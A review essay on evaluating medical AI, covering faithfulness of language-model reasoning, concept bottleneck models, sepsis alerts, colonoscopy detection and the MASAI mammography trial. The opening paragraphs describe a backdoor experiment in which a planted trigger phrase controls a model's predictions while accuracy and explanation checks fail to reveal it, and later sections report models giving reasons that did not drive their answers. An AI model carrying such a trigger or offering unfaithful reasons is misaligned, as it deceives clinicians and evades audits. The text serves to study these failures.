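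Their experiments give partial support. They planted a rare phrase in the training data of a model that predicts which Telegram posts people will forward widely. As they planted it more often, the success rate of attacks that used the phrase to control the prediction rose from 28% to 88%. The model's accuracy in ordinary tests also rose, from 73% to 89%. The only measure that tracked the problem compared how much weight the model gave each feature with a trusted reference. The distance between the two grew from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below 0.20, the limit that Shakhovska and colleagues use elsewhere to withhold a certificate.

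In a similar test on a language model, the attack eventually succeeded every time, and neither the usual checks nor the explanation check revealed it on clean text. Most of the evidence comes from social media posts. The only medical example is a small table of breast tumour measurements. The profile also describes a model's behaviour over a whole set of cases, as an audit does, so the results are compatible with Chapagai and colleagues' finding that the map for a single film adds almost nothing beyond the model's confidence.

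### Do the reasons a language model gives affect its answer?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran erasure tests on the written reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, a version of Google's Gemma trained for medicine. They used 150 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and counted a concept as causal if removing it changed the answer.

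One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini answered that the baby would probably have low parathyroid hormone. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the question did not change this answer, so that concept counted as unused. Removing the heart defect did change it, so the defect counted as causal.

Over all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal. Three things that might reassure a doctor did not raise that figure:

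- **A correct answer.** The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can get the right answer by matching a typical patient to a typical diagnosis, then write textbook reasons for it.
- **The same answer every time.** They asked each question ten times. The more consistent a model's answers were, the fewer of its cited concepts were causal (a correlation of −0.47). A shortcut can produce the same answer ten times as easily as sound reasoning can.
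- **The same answer from another model.** Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. Two models can therefore agree without supporting each other's reasons.

The other 77% of reasons were not necessarily invented. If a patient has two signs and either would justify immediate care, deleting one doesn't change the answer, even if the model used both. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, an audit of fast decision models, notes that removing one item at a time misses this redundancy. Models get more of the easy questions right, and those questions probably contain more redundant clues. That alone could make explanations of correct answers look less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. On the easy questions, only 3.5% of the concepts that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, cited were causal,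 compared with 38% on the hard ones.

Chance, by contrast, can inflate the share of concepts that appear causal. OpenBioLLM-8B gave its usual answer in only 73% of the repeated runs, so its answer changed about a quarter of the time even when nothing was deleted. Its share of causal concepts was 28%. If the researchers allowed the same randomness when they deleted concepts, most of that share could be noise, which would also help explain why models with inconsistent answers seemed more faithful. A fairer test would delete related clues together and subtract the changes that occur when nothing is deleted.

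The low overlap between models is even weaker evidence. When a single model answered the same question ten times, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so two different models overlapped about as much as one model did with itself. Overlap is probably low in part because the measure counts different wordings of the same idea as different concepts.

The reassuring signs still don't show that the reasoning is sound, because none of them tests it. Agreement between repeated answers can help show which answers are right, as Han and colleagues found for Gemini and GPT-5, but it is not evidence that the listed reasons produced those answers. Rewording the question is another simple check. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question without changing the clinical facts. MedGemma gave the same answer about 90% of the time, and OpenBioLLM only 49%. When harmless rewording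 changes the diagnosis, a doctor has good reason to doubt the answer, whatever explanation comes with it.

### Models built from clinical concepts

Some researchers build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that doctors have names for, such as whether a breast lump has a smooth or an irregular edge, and then calculates the diagnosis from them. If the model labels the edge smooth but a radiologist sees that it is irregular, she has found an error without knowing the diagnosis. She can then correct the feature and see how the model's diagnosis changes.

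Such a model can still be unfaithful, because training can hide extra information about the diagnosis in the concept scores. A score for "irregular edge" might also partly reflect the lump's size. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, describes a test for this, in which researchers replace the scores with the true values. The diagnosis should improve if it depends on the concepts in the way it appears to. If it gets worse, the model was relying on hidden information that the correction removed.

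Other tests of these models measure different things. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) measures plausibility by counting how many of a film's reference concepts appear among the model's highest-ranked concepts. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) offers a guarantee about what its model can depend on, using nodule features rated by radiologists. This guarantee is a form of faithfulness, and the paper says it does not cover plausibility. A hospital would want evidence of both plausibility and faithfulness.

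Correcting the concepts can help, but the benefit varies widely. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong concept with the right one raised the AUROC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. These are best cases because the researchers already knew which concepts were wrong, whereas a radiologist would overlook some errors and introduce others.

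Correcting only some of a model's mistakes can make its diagnosis worse. Suppose a model wrongly rates a benign lump's edge as suspicious and its shape as harmless, and the two mistakes cancel out. If a radiologist corrects only the shape, both features are now rated suspicious, and the model may report a cancer.

Developers can train models to reduce this kind of harm, but Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show that a lower figure for harm can be deceptive. They measure each change by the usual training penalty, where lower is better. On average,

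penalty after correction = penalty before + harm − gain

Harm is the average increase in the model's penalty from corrections that made the prediction worse, and gain is the average decrease from those that made it better. In an invented example, one model has a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.10, so corrections lower its penalty by 0.08. Another has a harm of 0.01 and a gain of 0.05, so corrections lower its penalty by 0.04. The second model looks safer because its harm is lower, but it benefits less from the expert. A model that ignored the radiologist completely would have no harm and no gain.

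Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound. They compared models trained to do well on average across possible corrections with models trained to do well on the worst correction. To isolate the effect of the corrections, they started both from the same uncorrected predictions. In all 21 comparisons, which covered seven combinations of training data and three image collections, training for the worst case reduced the gain from corrections by more than it reduced the harm. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier for both the gain and the harm from corrections, and for the model's performance before and after them. The corrections in this study came from agreed expert labels, so the results don't show what happens when a radiologist corrects a concept wrongly.

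Concepts can also help with an audit. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reduced the weight of misleading concepts in models for ovarian ultrasound and chest X-rays, which corrected some false predictions. The evidence comes from selected cases. Changing a weight also affects predictions for every other patient, so the developer would have to retest the whole model before anyone used it.

When a model has no built-in concepts, researchers can look for recognisable features in its internal numbers. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts hundreds or thousands of these numbers into a short list of active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as fluid around the lung. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that ten such features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical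 image model's performance on further tasks. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) reported that features extracted from a chest X-ray model were easier to interpret than the model's raw numbers.

In both studies, a language model named the features, but a convincing name doesn't prove what a feature responds to. An auditor could test a feature called "chest drain" by removing drains from films and checking whether the feature switches off. To be useful for warning of errors in a single patient's case, the feature would also have to catch errors that the model's confidence misses, at a hospital that supplied none of the training films.

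## Validation studies and trials: does a correct output matter to the patient?

Tests on past cases rarely show whether a correct output helps the patient, because they only compare the model's output with a label. Several systems have predicted their labels well even though the labels didn't capture what patients needed.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the chest-drain problem in a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. The network's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.87, about the same as in earlier published work. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were on films without a drain.

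Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the test films that showed a collapsed lung and recorded which had a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive results were right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall result mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The model did worse on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated collapse can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

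A doctor could see the drain on a flagged film. The missed collapses were harder to notice because the model did not flag them, and the pattern appeared only when someone reviewed many of them together.

In the same study, a model that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter, since worn joints are rarely urgent or surprising. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 had a more worrying gap. It caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is most likely to miss.

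Drains also explained much of an apparent sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a collapsed-lung model performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the films for drains. Comparing men with women would have shown the gap but not its cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits based on recorded attributes cannot find a group that nobody recorded. Newer models can also have hidden failures. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that average accuracy can be good even when performance on particular findings collapses.

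### Predicting cost instead of illness

Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used commercial program that health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The program was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

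Cost had looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy. In an invented example, two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees several specialists, and the care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and the care costs $5,000. A model that predicted both costs exactly would still put the second patient well down the list for help.

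A doctor who knew the second patient might find the low score odd, but one odd score has many possible explanations. Checking the prediction against the patient's medical bills the next year would make the model look right. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing signs of uncontrolled illness in Black and White patients with the same score, which no doctor could do with only her own patients.

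### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

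Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). By subtraction, 843 of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so about 12% were correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment was late.

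Part of the trouble was how Epic labelled sepsis. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the model had in essence learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he said its analysis wasn't wrong.

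In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered by discarding the model's later scores, in two steps, for 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
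| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, and those orders probably affected the score. The model also had less information earlier in a stay, which may explain some of the drop.

A nurse can see that a patient is already on antibiotics and ignore the alert. A less obvious danger is that a doctor takes the alert as independent support for her diagnosis, when her own blood-culture order may have helped trigger it.

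### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the doctor's first relevant order, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version seems to depend much less on what doctors have already done.

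Most of the alerts are still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss far more sepsis than it expected.

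The AUROC also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one, when they used each patient's highest score. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. The second result is closer to what nurses experience, because they get alerts one at a time and don't know which score will be the patient's highest. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts caused later correct ones to be muted.

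The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and scored the same outputs against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used in US hospital quality reports, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (the usual research definition), and 0.85 with the definition designed for public-health surveillance.

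Even an alert that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 hours before onset might come after a doctor would have started antibiotics. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. In the four-system study, the typical warning came 1.9 hours before onset at Emory and 4.2 hours before at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The two studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough.

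The research definition also requires the doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their study therefore leaves out patients with untreated sepsis, the ones an alert could help most.

### What the alerts change

Ranking a patient highly counts the same toward a model's AUROC whether or not a doctor is already treating her. Accuracy has the same problem, and it can also be misleading when a condition is rare. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 97% accurate. Gitau gives a similar warning about bone marrow, where plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of the cells, so a model can be highly accurate while missing the cells that decide the diagnosis.

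Net benefit, the measure that subtracts weighted false alarms from true positives, comes closer to the clinical question because it includes the harm of each error. At one threshold in the Mass General Brigham study, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of its alerts were right. That works out at about 24 true alerts and 188 false ones per 1,000 encounters. If the response is a quick bedside check, a hospital might accept a decision threshold of 5%, at which 19 needless checks cost as much as one caught case is worth:

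24 − 188/19 ≈ +14

If the response is a course of strong antibiotics for everybody flagged, the hospital might want a threshold of 20%:

24 − 188/4 = −23

So the same alerts can justify assessing patients without justifying treatment. In their own net-benefit analysis, Dutta and colleagues found more benefit under the research and quality-reporting definitions than under the surveillance definition.

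By this reasoning, even a poor model can be useful if responding to its alerts takes little effort. Epic's first version produced 38 alerts for each late-treated patient. If each check took ten minutes, a nurse would have spent about six hours on checks for each such patient, which some hospitals would accept. They would still need another way to find the two-thirds of cases that the model missed.

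However, the calculation overstates the benefit if it counts alerts that could not help as true positives. If doctors were already treating 18 of the 24 patients, only 6 alerts could help and 206 would be unnecessary. At the 5% threshold, the net benefit would be 6 − 206/19, or about −5. A trial avoids this problem by comparing patients' outcomes with and without the alerts.

Trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist together cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the next 28 days, the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The message may have mattered as much as the flag, because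 it went to someone whose job was to get the drug to the patient.

The same review covers a trial in Thailand of a model with an AUROC of 0.93. The alert cut the median wait for antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46, perhaps because most patients there were already getting them within an hour. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a randomised rollout by Scott and colleagues, in which 39.0% of patients with the alert and 38.9% of those without it got early treatment. The alert had no material effect on septic shock.

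*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. Other improvements that hospitals made at the same time could also have contributed to this difference. None of these results establishes whether Epic's model helps patients. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations that responded to the alerts differently had published evidence that the first version helped patients. The four-system study of the second version did not measure its effect on deaths.

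### More polyps, but perhaps not less cancer

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, small growths that occasionally turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Trials usually judge CADe by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp. But the outcome that matters is whether fewer people get bowel cancer or die of it.

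CADe raises the detection rate, and much of the gain comes from small polyps. According to GastroScholar, a 2024 meta-analysis of randomised trials found that CADe increased the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and reduced the rate of missed adenomas by 55%.

Suppose doctors find adenomas in 400 of 1,000 patients without the software and in 480 with it, and the software is right about all 80 of the extra patients. Suppose one of them had an adenoma that would have become cancer before the next examination. That person benefits greatly, but the other 79 have a polyp removed, and may need another colonoscopy sooner, without benefiting. These figures are invented, and nobody knows what proportion of the extra patients benefit in practice.

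Testing whether computer-aided detection (CADe) prevents bowel cancer would take a very large trial. If 5 in 1,000 people developed bowel cancer over ten years and CADe prevented a tenth of those cancers, researchers would need about 300,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Guideline panels have had to decide without that evidence. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) reviewed 44 randomised trials, according to Patient Care's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* (2025). AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence on cancer and cancer deaths was of very low certainty. A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* used the same evidence review and recommended against CADe, as The Hospitalist (2025) reported. The two panels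 therefore probably disagreed about how to weigh an uncertain benefit against more procedures.

Benjamin Lebwohl, an author of the AGA guideline, was confident that AI would lead to more polyp removals and colonoscopies, but less sure that it would reduce colon cancer, according to *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* (Becker's ASC Review). In a statement quoted by Patient Care (2025), his co-author Shahnaz Sultan said that the software was finding lesions that are easy to detect. The AGA says that doctors should not feel obliged to use CADe, and it planned to update the guideline within one to two years.

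### A trial that counted the cancers screening missed

Researchers can test whether extra detections matter to patients sooner in breast screening than in bowel screening, by counting interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. Many are aggressive or advanced, so a programme that finds more cancer but leaves just as many interval cancers may be finding cancers that matter less to patients.

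The main outcome of the Swedish MASAI trial was interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also marked suspicious areas.

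| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
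| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the worst plausible result was an 18% increase, within the accepted limit. An earlier analysis had found that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

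ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That claim is too strong, because the confidence interval includes no reduction at all. The lower counts of large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions.

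Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. The first two rows of the table add up to 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Two randomly chosen groups of the same size should develop about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the 65 extra cancers must be either harmless or ones that the AI group's screening found early. Each harmless cancer found raises sensitivity because it counts as a success. If all 65 were harmless, sensitivity without them would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, which is closer to the standard group's 73.8%.

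Most of the extra cancers were probably not harmless. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, says that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. The next screening round will help settle this, because if AI found cancers early, fewer should turn up in that group next time.

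At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports the relevance of AI marks and scores only in that workflow. It does not show that every mark was worth acting on. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

### What a clinician can notice

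Clinicians can often tell that an output is irrelevant when the reason lies in the patient's current situation, but they cannot see what would have happened without the output, or the patients for whom the system produced none.

| System | What one patient can reveal | What only many patients can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed-lung model | The patient already has a drain | The model misses more collapsed lungs when there is no drain |
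| Cost-based risk score | A very sick patient has a low score | Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score |
| Sepsis alert | The patient is already on antibiotics | Most alerts come after doctors have acted, or most cases get no alert |
| Polyp detection | The box surrounds a bubble, or the patient is too ill for a small polyp to matter | Whether removing the extra polyps prevents cancer |
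| Mammography AI | The mark is on a scar from an old operation | Whether interval cancers fall, and how many of the extra cancers were harmless |

A doctor can dismiss an output as irrelevant without disputing it. If she ignores a sepsis alert because the patient is already on antibiotics, she agrees with the diagnosis and doesn't need to judge the model's accuracy. But if most alerts are like this one, she may start to dismiss them by habit, including an alert for a patient nobody has treated.

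Experience cannot replace follow-up when the effect is small. If a radiologist screened 5,000 women, at MASAI's rates about 8 of them would have an interval cancer with AI support and about 9 without it. Chance could easily change either number by three, so she could use the system for years without being able to tell whether it helped.

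## Experiments with clinicians: how displayed confidence and explanations change decisions

A heat map may change a doctor's decision even if it cannot reveal the model's errors. To test this, researchers show people the same cases with different displays and compare their decisions. People can become more accurate just by following a good model more often, so a useful experiment needs separate results for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong.

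### Four displays for skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, reports two online experiments with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026. The detailed results here come from the preprint. Its two main figures for lay people match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

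In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 9.5 of these on average. In addition, 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

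Each participant saw one of four displays, chosen at random. The basic display gave the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others showed a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation. Participants were also randomly assigned either to answer before seeing the AI's output or to see it from the start.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations, while separate networks made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis, asked it for the reasons, and told it to list only features it was certain of. The explanations therefore could not be based on how the network had reached its answer, and GPT-4V gave reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. In effect, the experiment tested plausible explanations, with no basis for assuming that they matched the network's reasoning.

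### Lay people followed the written reasons

Lay people judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
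| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is a, then

overall change = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

For written explanations, with the AI right about 10 photographs in 12, this is 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about +7.7. Compared with the basic display, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when a is 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, written explanations would produce more right answers than the basic display as long as the model's accuracy stayed above about 58%.

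That calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is wrong for melanoma. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, so lay people using the AI raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

The individual comparisons are also less certain than they look in the table. The difference between written explanations and the basic display could be due to chance, both when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and when it was wrong (p = 0.11). The better-supported result, which combines both cases, is that with written explanations, people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right (p = 0.03).

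Lay people did not seem to judge the quality of the written explanations, which three dermatologists had rated for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read it still gained about 9 points more than people who saw similar photographs.

The wrong explanations rarely contained invented features. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, citing a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are slightly asymmetrical too. A reader who checked the explanation against the photograph would have found it roughly true and might have trusted the diagnosis more. To reject the diagnosis, she would have needed to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical in that way.

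### Did the physicians resist wrong answers?

The physicians' task was much harder. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs. The AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the basic display, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with written explanations.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. But this basic display also included the AI's confidence, and its 8-point lead over written explanations could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points behind to 21 points ahead. When Xu and colleagues counted all three of a physician's diagnoses instead of only the first, heat maps gave the largest gain (48.8 points) and the basic display came second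 (45.0). Written explanations came last by both measures, but the experiment does not establish that they hurt physicians' performance.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. This may be partly true, but the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so it could not fall much. Suppose a physician thinks a photograph of Lyme disease shows ringworm, then changes her answer to eczema because the AI suggests it. She has followed a wrong output, but her accuracy is unchanged because her first answer was also wrong. The lay people started at about 70%, so their mistakes showed clearly in their accuracy.

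Xu and colleagues included medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They call a participant deferential if the AI was also right on every photograph the participant got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13 points. Columbia DBMI describes this as evidence that resistance to bad advice grows with clinical experience.

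However, this measure can label people as deferential even if they ignored the AI. A physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of misjudging both photographs that the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For a lay person who was right 70% of the time, the chance would be 9% (0.3²), so the label is stronger evidence of deference among lay people than among physicians.

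The same flaw affects the finding, which appears in some form in both university articles, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Some of this gap is built into the definition, because less accurate people are more likely to get both photographs wrong even if they ignore the AI. The chance is 16% for someone who is right 60% of the time and 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time. To measure deference properly, researchers would count how often physicians changed a correct first answer when the AI was wrong.

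Written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among physicians who saw the explanations, compared with 0.08 among physicians without the AI. For lay people, the explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and thought harder about it. Only about a quarter of the 153 physicians saw written explanations, so the higher correlation is based on few people.

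### Reasoning step by step, or a list of possibilities

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more favourable result for written explanations. They recruited 101 US radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each read 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short patient history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis.

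One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which was given the same history and images. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
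| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Agreed with a right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Agreed with a right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

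Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance. The last row of the table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% when they saw almost no explanation. When a right diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, they still agreed with it 94% of the time, so they either didn't notice the faults or didn't think the faults mattered.

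Part of the gain came from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more correct diagnosis in 20, accepted 91% of the time, could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 4.5 points. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, so better advice could account for more than half of that difference.

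Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). They then looked only at cases where all three formats were right, or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. On these, radiologists were right 90% of the time with a single diagnosis, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the ranked list, and the effect of step-by-step reasoning was not statistically significant. As they point out, this second check leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference.

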